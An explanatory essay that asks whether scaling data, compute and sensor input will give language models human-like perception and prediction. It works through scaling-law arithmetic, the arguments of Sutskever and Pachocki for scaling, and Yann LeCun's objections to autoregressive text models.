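# Will more data, compute and sensor input give language models human-like perception and prediction?

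## What is being scaled, and what "human-like" would mean

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all start out this way. Since about 2020, their developers have improved them in large part by scaling them up, which means giving them more adjustable numbers, training them on more text and using more computation to do it. They have also added other kinds of data, or modalities, such as images, sound, video and robot sensor readings. Some researchers expect this approach to keep working until models perceive the world and anticipate events about as well as people do. Others think that progress has slowed, or that the present design cannot reach that level at any size.

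If scaling up data, compute and sensor input is enough for human-like perception and prediction, forecasting when language models will get there mostly means forecasting budgets, chips and data, and past trends are some guide to those. Otherwise, the date depends on an invention nobody has made yet, and past trends are little help.

### Guessing the next token

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses an open model, OLMo 2, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Its tokens average just under five characters each on web text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, in which each layer lets every position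 in the text draw information from any earlier position within the stretch the model can process at once. The model then outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary being the next one.

At first these probabilities are useless, because the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) start at random. As Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the training program takes a real passage, has the model give probabilities for each token based on the tokens before it, and measures the error. It then works backward through the layers, shifting each parameter a little in the direction that makes the real passage more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the token that actually comes next. Later stages build on this one, called pretraining. A notable example is reinforcement learning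 (RL), which rewards a model for answers or actions that succeed.

Predicting text well requires knowledge. Anyone who can predict the last line of a proof understands something of the proof. Greene makes this point through compression. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it into a smaller file, and it can only do so by exploiting regularities in the text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) goes further, writing that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

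A Transformer can process images, sound and sensor readings as well as words. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A single simple layer turned each patch into an embedding the same length as a word's, and the same Transformer then processed both patches and words. Engineers treat sound in much the same way, cutting a recording into short slices and turning each into an embedding or a token from a fixed set. They can also round a robot's joint angle or grip force to one of a few hundred levels and give each level its own token. When patches and words share one Transformer from the first layer on, engineers call it early fusion. In late fusion, a separate network processes the images first, and only its output enters the language model. Developers commonly build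 late-fusion models by attaching a trained image network to a language model already trained on text, but Shukor and colleagues also trained late-fusion models from scratch on images and text together.

A model can take in a kind of input, though, without learning to predict it. The models of Shukor and colleagues take in images and text but produce only text, so their training rewards them for predicting words and never for predicting the next image. Researchers who want models to anticipate the physical world disagree about whether a model should predict every pixel of what comes next or a compressed representation of it (latent prediction).

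### Loss

The measure of how badly a model predicts is its loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for the other tokens and average. With invented probabilities the sum looks like this:

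| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.76 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 16, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 4% instead of 2%, the loss on that token would have been 0.69 nats lower, and the average would have dropped to 2.53. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

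Real measurements use large amounts of text that the model has not seen in training. They are hard to compare across model families because different tokenizers and datasets give different scores (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). To interpret a loss of 1.9, one must know which text was used and how it was split into tokens.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with size in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations), with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over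 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that has since become standard:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the results of their training runs.

A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained Transformer with N parameters cannot match an ideal predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from finite training, since the model has seen only D tokens and has made a limited number of adjustments. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero. E is the loss that would remain if they did. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text", the uncertainty in language that remains even for an ideal predictor. For example, someone who has written "I really like" may continue with "chocolate" or "jazz", and no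 amount of training can determine which.

Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per training token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the program works backward to correct the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. These constants describe the text and training methods of 2022, and other data or methods give different ones. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and so 100 times the compute, give 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The next two rows repeat this step.

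| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Excess over the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The practical lesson of the 2022 work was to increase model size and training data together. Earlier developers had put most of their compute into size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 (2020) and Gopher (2021) had only one or two training tokens per parameter, whereas the rule of thumb from Chinchilla is about 20. Several teams have since re-examined the Chinchilla result, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms its advice on how to divide compute.

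The constants have proved less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. The re-estimate puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With these constants, the same hundredfold step takes the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The curve keeps its shape, but Chinchilla is now 0.16 nats above the floor instead of 0.25, so about a third of the room for improvement was an artefact of the fit.

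That is a reason to be careful with E in general. Researchers infer the floor by extending a curve; nobody has observed it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to find it in the mid-twentieth century by having people guess the next character of a text, and thought that predictability stopped improving after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues ran the same test on four language models. On web text, the surprise per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though it did seem to reach one on poems. So the floor depends on how much context the model can use, and its true level for ordinary prose is unknown. It also depends on the material. When Shukor and colleagues fitted the same formula to models trained on images and text, E was 1.57 for image captions and 2.22 for plain text.

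### Steady progress or diminishing returns

Both camps can cite the table above. In the last column, every hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor, which is very nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A forecaster who sees that regularity hold over many orders of magnitude has good reason to extend it. But the absolute gains shrink as the compute grows. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, or about 6% of the total, the next by 0.06 nats and the one after that by 0.03, and each takes 100 times as much compute as the one before.

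The formula cannot settle which description is more useful, because it has no term for how much a given drop in loss matters. Small differences add up: about 0.12 nats per token becomes more than 120 nats over a 1,000-token passage, so the bigger model gives the real passage a probability some 10^53 times higher. The average also doesn't show which tokens improved. Scheibner and colleagues found that with long contexts, a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. Those tokens leave almost no room for improvement, so a slight drop in the average can come from a large drop on the few hard ones. It can equally come from better knowledge of trivia, so judging the improvement requires looking at what the models can do.

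### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about scaling often conflate three claims: that loss keeps falling, that useful abilities keep growing, and that perception and prediction become human-like. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

Falling loss and growing abilities are plainly related. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but its perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference in loss of 0.08 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, a large gain for such a small difference in loss. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and econometrics, despite its lower loss.

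A model's abilities can also improve while its pretraining loss stays the same, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that AI has stalled. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that almost all the progress in that time came from the stages after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

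The step to human-like prediction is the longest. Models overtook people years ago at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of web pages, for a total of 18,530 guesses. People were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters also beat every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest. Some of the gap may come from the odd way tokenizers split words, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

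If "human-like prediction" meant predicting text, language models would already have surpassed it, and every further fall in loss would make them less like people. The debate is about a different skill, predicting events in the world. People foresee that a glass pushed over the edge of a table will fall, that the car ahead is about to pull out, and how their own next movement will change the scene. Researchers call the internal machinery for this a world model. Whether a model that achieves a low loss on text also acquires a world model is a question for experiment.

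### What "human-like" can mean

In the plainest sense, a model is human-like if it gets as many answers right as people do. Most benchmarks measure this, and it is enough for many practical purposes, such as inspecting parts for cracks.

Equal accuracy can hide very different ways of seeing, and so some researchers ask for the same pattern of errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made this measurable under the name of error consistency. Show a person and a model the same images and count how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Then subtract the agreement that would arise by luck. In one of their experiments, with black silhouettes of objects, people were right on 75% of images and the image-recognition networks on 54%. Two observers with those scores and no connection at all would agree on 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 52% of images.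 The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if a person and a network agreed on 64% of silhouettes, κ would be 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Zero means no more agreement than luck provides, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same images. On line drawings, and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks of 2020 scored close to zero against people while agreeing strongly with one another. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, added the error bars that earlier work had lacked. The general difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between one model and another did not. A high κ would not prove that a model sees as people do, since two different procedures can produce the same mistakes. A κ near zero is the more telling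 result, because it rules out a shared strategy. This sense of "human-like" matters most where people must foresee a machine's failures, as a driver does who has to decide when to take back the wheel.

A third standard is learning from an amount of experience similar to a person's. Someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many. The comparison is rough and leaves out everything the person saw, touched and did, which is one reason advocates of video and robot data think models need that kind of data. A model can match people on accuracy and still fall far short of this standard. Whether that matters depends on the task. Where data are plentiful, the inefficiency only raises the cost of training, but a household robot that needs a thousand demonstrations to learn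 to use an unfamiliar cupboard would be hard to use in practice.

### What "limit" can mean

The phrase "scaling is hitting a limit" is equally ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to the floor E, but a model that reached E would predict text as well as text can be predicted. E limits the score on that one task, and no known formula converts it into a limit on ability.

Lack of data is a different obstacle, and it limits progress sooner. If developers could find no more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.163 on the 2022 constants. Even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the 1.81 that a finite model reaches with ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so it doesn't cover training on repeated text.

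Cost doesn't rule out further scaling in principle. If the next halving of the excess loss takes 100 times the compute, whether anyone pays for it will depend on chip prices, improvements in training methods and how much customers will spend on the result.

The most radical claim is that a Transformer cannot learn some things from its training at any size or budget. The scaling law is a poor test of this. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E, the loss floor, as the randomness of language, but they fitted it to Transformers alone. If all Transformers missed the same regularity, their losses would level off a little higher, and the fit would include the difference in E. A skill that matters for only a few tokens in a million would barely affect the average loss, whether or not Transformers could learn it. The remedy also depends on which part of the design is at fault. *The pitfalls of next-token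 prediction* (2024) attributes certain failures to training on the next token rather than to the Transformer itself. If so, a developer could keep the network and change what it learns to predict.

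## The case that scaling will be enough

People who expect scaling to succeed think that a Transformer that learns by prediction already has every essential part and needs only more data and compute. They argue partly from what good prediction requires of a model and partly from the history of AI, then extend the conclusion from text to sensory input.

### Why better prediction should mean a better model of the world

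Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the first argument in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (Thompson, 2023). He called text a projection of the world and argued that a network has to recover some of what lies behind text to predict it accurately, in finer detail as its predictions improve. His example is a detective novel in which the detective announces the murderer's name on the last page. A model must have followed the clues to give the right name a high probability.

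His successor Pachocki relies on the same idea. Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that tracking progress on better compressors is key to understanding the advances in AI, and The Decoder reports him telling the journal *Nature* that pretraining builds a "world model". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits.
2. Text has regularities because the people who write it, and the world they write about, behave in regular ways.
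3. Once a model has exploited the shallow regularities, such as spelling and stock phrases, it can save many more bits only by representing whatever produced the text, such as a plot or a writer's intentions.
4. Training a large enough network on enough text finds those representations.

The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result, and hardly anyone disputes that text reflects the world. The claim about shallow regularities is plausible because a model has to generalise. It cannot store every passage with its continuation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible passages of just 20 tokens. But a large collection of shortcuts can also generalise, and might predict most passages nearly as well as a real grasp of the plot would.

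No theory predicts whether training will produce the representations or only the shortcuts, so the question is empirical. Pachocki (2026) admits in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that its large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Sutskever's own evidence is an experiment from before the Transformer. OpenAI trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product. The network wasn't trained to identify opinions, but knowing the reviewer's opinion helps predict the next character. So training a network to predict text can lead it to represent a hidden cause of that text. This cause was easy to find, though, because a reviewer's opinion affects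 almost every line. How a glass falls is harder to represent and affects far fewer tokens.

Language models can do more than recite text they have stored. Greene tested Qwen3, a family of open models, on news articles published a year after the models' release. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text, while the smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and one with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. Because the articles were newer than the models, stored text can't explain much of that gap.

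However, whoever unpacks the file also needs the model. If the smallest model's 600 megabytes count as part of the file, the compressed size rises to 4,801 bits per byte on a one-megabyte sample. Greene estimates that it would take about 2.88 gigabytes of news before this model beat zstd, a newer compression program. Sender and receiver can avoid sending the model by starting with identical random parameters and training in step. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current model, and then both copies learn from that batch. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses, plus a short program. Storing text in extra parameters doesn't shorten the message, because the model has to predict each batch before it learns from it. A low loss on a single pass through the data is therefore real compression, though it is still unknown which regularities the model used.

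Sutskever argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model trained to predict human text could surpass the people who wrote it. Predicting a token well, he said, means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the writer's thoughts and traits. A model that had learned how thoughts and traits produce behaviour could predict what a person with much greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

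### The bitter lesson

The historical argument starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers usually plan as if their compute were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

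The classic example is chess, where most researchers had worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead relied on massive, deep search with special hardware, and Sutton says those researchers took the defeat badly. He finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay that the general methods Sutton has in mind are above all search and learning.

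Computer vision matters most here. Its turning point came in 2012, when Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network that broke the record on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Sutskever told Huang that he had been sure of the approach about two years earlier. He reasoned that a large, deep network has some setting of its parameters that solves a hard task, and that training it on a big dataset with a lot of compute will find that setting. The methods most researchers then preferred had elegant theory behind them but could not represent a good solution however they were configured.

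Sutskever's reasoning makes it harder to leave architecture out of the discussion. He dismissed the rival methods because of what they could not represent at any scale, and critics of the Transformer now say much the same about it.

In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues quantified the historical pattern with power laws. They also found that a Transformer's shape, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly affected its loss compared with its size. Their comparison with recurrent networks showed that the benefit of scale also depends on the model's design. Recurrent networks matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has to use a long stretch of context.

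In the same year, the independent writer Gwern Branwen named the optimistic view in an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once. The essay was a response to GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

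Sutton does not accept this application of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models are a dead end. He said they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that would let experience correct them.

This view is consistent with Sutton's 2019 essay, which recommends methods that keep improving with compute and warns against building in what people already know. A model that learns from trillions of human-written words fits the recommendation, since its learning method is general and it uses enormous compute. But it arguably also does what the essay warns against, because nearly all its material is human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake it, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Anyone who cites the essay in favour of language models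 has to assume that predicting the available data will keep improving with more compute, and the record in chess and vision doesn't establish that.

### From text to the senses

If text is a projection of the world, so is video, and video contains much that people rarely write down. Books seldom mention, for example, that a cup stays where it is when someone walks in front of it. A Transformer can take video, sound and sensor readings as tokens, so on this view developers can treat perception as more data from the same world and apply a method that already works.

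In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that vision adds things text does not capture, but that a model could also learn most of what vision teaches from text, more slowly. He said people take in far fewer words than a language model, so they depend heavily on other sources, above all vision. A model reads so much text that it picks up a lot of visual information. For example, models that have never received an image can report that red is more similar to orange than to blue. When Huang asked whether a model could learn from video how an arm joins a shoulder and how the parts move, Sutskever said yes. He expected sound to help too, though probably less than images or video.

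Sutskever also distinguished the usefulness of a model that can see from what a model learns about the world by training on images. He recalled GPT-4 solving about 40% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition when it could see the diagrams, and at most 20% from text alone. That is evidence that seeing a diagram helps a model answer questions about it, but it is only weak evidence about whether training on images gives a model a better grasp of the world.

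The compression argument also covers only what a model has to predict. A model that predicts only captions can ignore everything in the picture that doesn't affect the caption. The argument applies in full to a model that predicts the video itself. But much of the detail in video, such as flickering leaves or image grain, takes bits to encode and teaches the model little about how things behave, a problem that is milder in text.

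Web text already existed when developers went looking for it, but someone has to produce the sensor data for robots, even though the model receives both as training data. Sutskever told Patel that OpenAI had been right to leave robotics, because running even a hundred robots would have been a giant operation that yielded little data. By 2023 he thought a company could make progress if it was willing to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of robots, with each generation slightly more useful than the last and collecting data to train the next.

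### How much invention the view allows

The strong form of this view is that no new architecture or basic idea is needed. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, defends something close to this in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Reasoning models already existed when McGrew spoke, so his claim covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

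Pachocki holds a weaker form of this view. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he writes that growing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. He acknowledges new algorithms and real feats of ingenuity, but regards them largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. He also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research themselves. If he is right, the need for a new invention might not delay progress for long, since scaled-up models could help find it.

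This version is easier to defend and harder to test. Suppose a laboratory with a very large computer introduces a new architecture that sees and anticipates as people do. Pachocki could call it one more discovery made in the course of scaling, while a critic could take it as proof that scaling alone was not enough. To decide between them, someone would have to train the old architecture with the same compute and data and see how far behind the new one it remained.

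Pachocki does not promise human-like AI either. He writes that the intelligence that comes from scaling is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that it only has to surpass people in enough respects to be very useful or very dangerous. Everything in his essay is compatible with models seeing the world quite differently from people.

Sutskever has moved further from the strong form. In 2023 he expected the existing approach to go "really, really far", but thought AGI would quite likely take a somewhat different form. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he called his new company "squarely an age of research company", and they discussed why people generalise better than models.

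### When the average improves and the skill does not

The most serious objection is that a lower average loss need not bring any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on foreseeing how objects will move, and that understanding physics properly would raise a model's probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%. The loss on each of them would drop by 2.2 nats, but the average over all tokens would drop by only 0.00022. On the 2022 constants, a hundredfold increase in compute over Chinchilla lowers the average by 0.12 nats, more than 500 times as much. A model could make that entire gain on other tokens and be no better at physics. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

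Branwen argues that training first reduces loss by learning easy patterns such as letter frequencies, spelling and grammar. As these run out, more of the remaining loss lies in passages where a good prediction requires keeping track of a situation or following an argument, so small improvements late in training can reflect deep abilities. The general direction is probably right. But the remaining loss also comes from an enormous number of obscure facts, and nothing guarantees that a model will learn physics before it has worked through them.

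A better answer is to change the data. If developers add enough video and robot recordings that one token in 100 depends on how objects move, the same improvement in skill lowers the average loss by 0.022 nats, a hundred times more, so the training signal for that skill is much stronger. Developers already adjust the mixture this way for other skills. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work of this kind, like deciding how much code to include in the training data. The architecture stays the same, so this approach is consistent with even the strong form of the claim, though developers now have to choose which skills to add data for.

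Developers can also reward the skill directly, using reinforcement learning in a later stage of training. Epoch AI finds that general capability began to grow almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reinforcement learning became widely used. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. In 2026 he discussed how to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with easily checked answers (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). Predicting physical events should be one of the easier cases, because a recording shows what happened next.

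Supporters can also point to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Raschka is struck by how well such figures still track models' performance in practice. That correlation is with performance in general, and the loss is measured on code, which matters a great deal to programmers.

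Forecasting a single ability also requires earlier scores on the task, to which a curve can be fitted. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by testing them on past results. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the common factor in many benchmark results or a rating based on human judgements, then use it to estimate the benchmark score. Where models have barely begun to show a skill, as with some kinds of physical work, there is little data to fit, and a forecaster who expects scaling to deliver that skill has to rely on the general argument for scaling.

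## The case that a different architecture is needed

Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end for building machines that understand the physical world. LeCun pioneered the convolutional neural network and shared the 2018 Turing Award. In November 2025, after twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. He warned of a "dead end" in *The New York Times* in January 2026, according to NYU Courant (2026), and told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in March that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*).

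In Seoul in October, LeCun said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict than language, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). His example was driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice, although nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving, and LeCun thinks the teenager's understanding comes from that experience.

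LeCun told Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). But he expects this to require a few conceptual breakthroughs that won't come from scaling. He makes four main arguments for this view.

### What a four-year-old has seen

The best known of them is a piece of arithmetic. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports the current version from a conference in Paris in July: a large language model trains on about 10^14 bytes of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* has the child's side of the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly one megabyte per second:

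16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes = 5.8 × 10^13 bytes

LeCun rounds this up to 10^14. By this estimate, a child's eyes deliver about as much data in four years as a model gets from text that would take a person 400,000 years to read. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and was still making the argument in late November (IT之家, 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

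In 2024 he put the training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, and the optic nerve's data rate at 20 megabytes per second. That gave the child about 10^15 bytes, 50 times as much as the model. He has since raised his figure for text fivefold and cut his figure for the nerve by a factor of 20, so the child no longer receives more data than the model. His conclusion has stayed the same, which suggests that it never depended much on the ratio.

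Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Someone who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 60 megabytes by this count but learns almost nothing, because each moment looks nearly the same as the one before. The raw rate is also uncertain, since other estimates for the optic nerve range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second. The low end would give the child only 7 × 10^12 bytes, a fourteenth of the model's text. Redundancy still has some use, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find, such as a cup staying on a table.

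People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They receive none of these bytes, yet they reason, talk and plan normally, so human-level intelligence cannot require visual data on this scale. They do hear, touch things and move around, so their case doesn't settle whether a mind needs some physical contact with the world.

The gap in words is more telling. Chinchilla was already trained on several thousand times as many words as a person takes in over twenty years. A child learns to talk from even fewer, which *AI Learning Efficiency* generously estimates at no more than 105 million in four years. Children must make up the difference, perhaps through their senses, a more efficient way of learning, or what evolution built in, but counting bytes can't distinguish between these explanations.

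Someone could accept the whole argument and still train a Transformer on video, as supporters of scaling propose. To rule that out, LeCun needs to explain why a Transformer would fail to learn from video.

### Errors that pile up

LeCun calls language models autoregressive. The software company Lokad explains the term in a review of one of his interviews: the model generates one token at a time, and each token goes back in as input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then

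P = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the longer answer's chance of being correct to 37%. So making errors ten times rarer only allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct, which would be a serious obstacle to long chains of reasoning.

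The formula is correct if errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them. Neither holds for current models. Those trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length often write down a wrong step, notice it and go back. Suppose that after a mistake, the model has a probability r of repairing it at each further token. The chance of being off course then settles at the point where new mistakes and repairs balance:

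P(off course) = e / (e + r)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each token (e) and, once off course, a 10% chance of recovering at each token (r). Its chance of ending a long answer off course is then e/(e + r), which is 0.01/0.11, or 9%. It ends on course 91% of the time, whether the answer is 1,000 tokens or 100,000. These rates are invented, but they show that even modest self-correction keeps the success rate from falling as answers get longer. Some tokens also carry more risk than others. If a 1,000-token proof contains ten real decisions and the rest is routine, a 1% error rate on the decisions gives a 90% chance of success.

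The argument still has some force where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo, as when a robot drops a glass. But it also applies to LeCun's own designs. Any model that predicts the future step by step from its own earlier predictions accumulates errors, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, lists this as a limitation of its robot planner. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun emphasizes a different objection, that language models do no real search for an answer.

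### Detail that nobody can predict

His third argument is that video is unlikely to fix the present approach. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,000 possible versions, and LeCun says nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames. Much of what determines the next frame is also missing from the earlier ones. He told Manyika that many people had instinctively tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into little squares and predicting the next few frames, but that "it doesn't work that well."

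If a ball rolling toward a post is equally likely to bounce left or right, a network trained to minimise the average error per pixel does best by predicting a faint ball on each side, a scene that will never occur. The network also wastes capacity on predicting flickering leaves and image grain.

LeCun's remedy is to predict something more abstract. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, temperature and quantity. It works because it leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. AMI Labs' launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), proposes doing the same with sensor data by learning abstract representations that omit unpredictable detail and making predictions among those representations.

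The number of possible frames is weaker evidence for needing a different architecture than it seems, because a model can generate a frame without listing all the possibilities. Text also has too many possible versions to list, yet a language model can generate it by predicting one token at a time. An image model can likewise predict one patch at a time, or it can use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in small steps. A diffusion model can produce a sharp ball on one side of the post in one run and on the other side in another.

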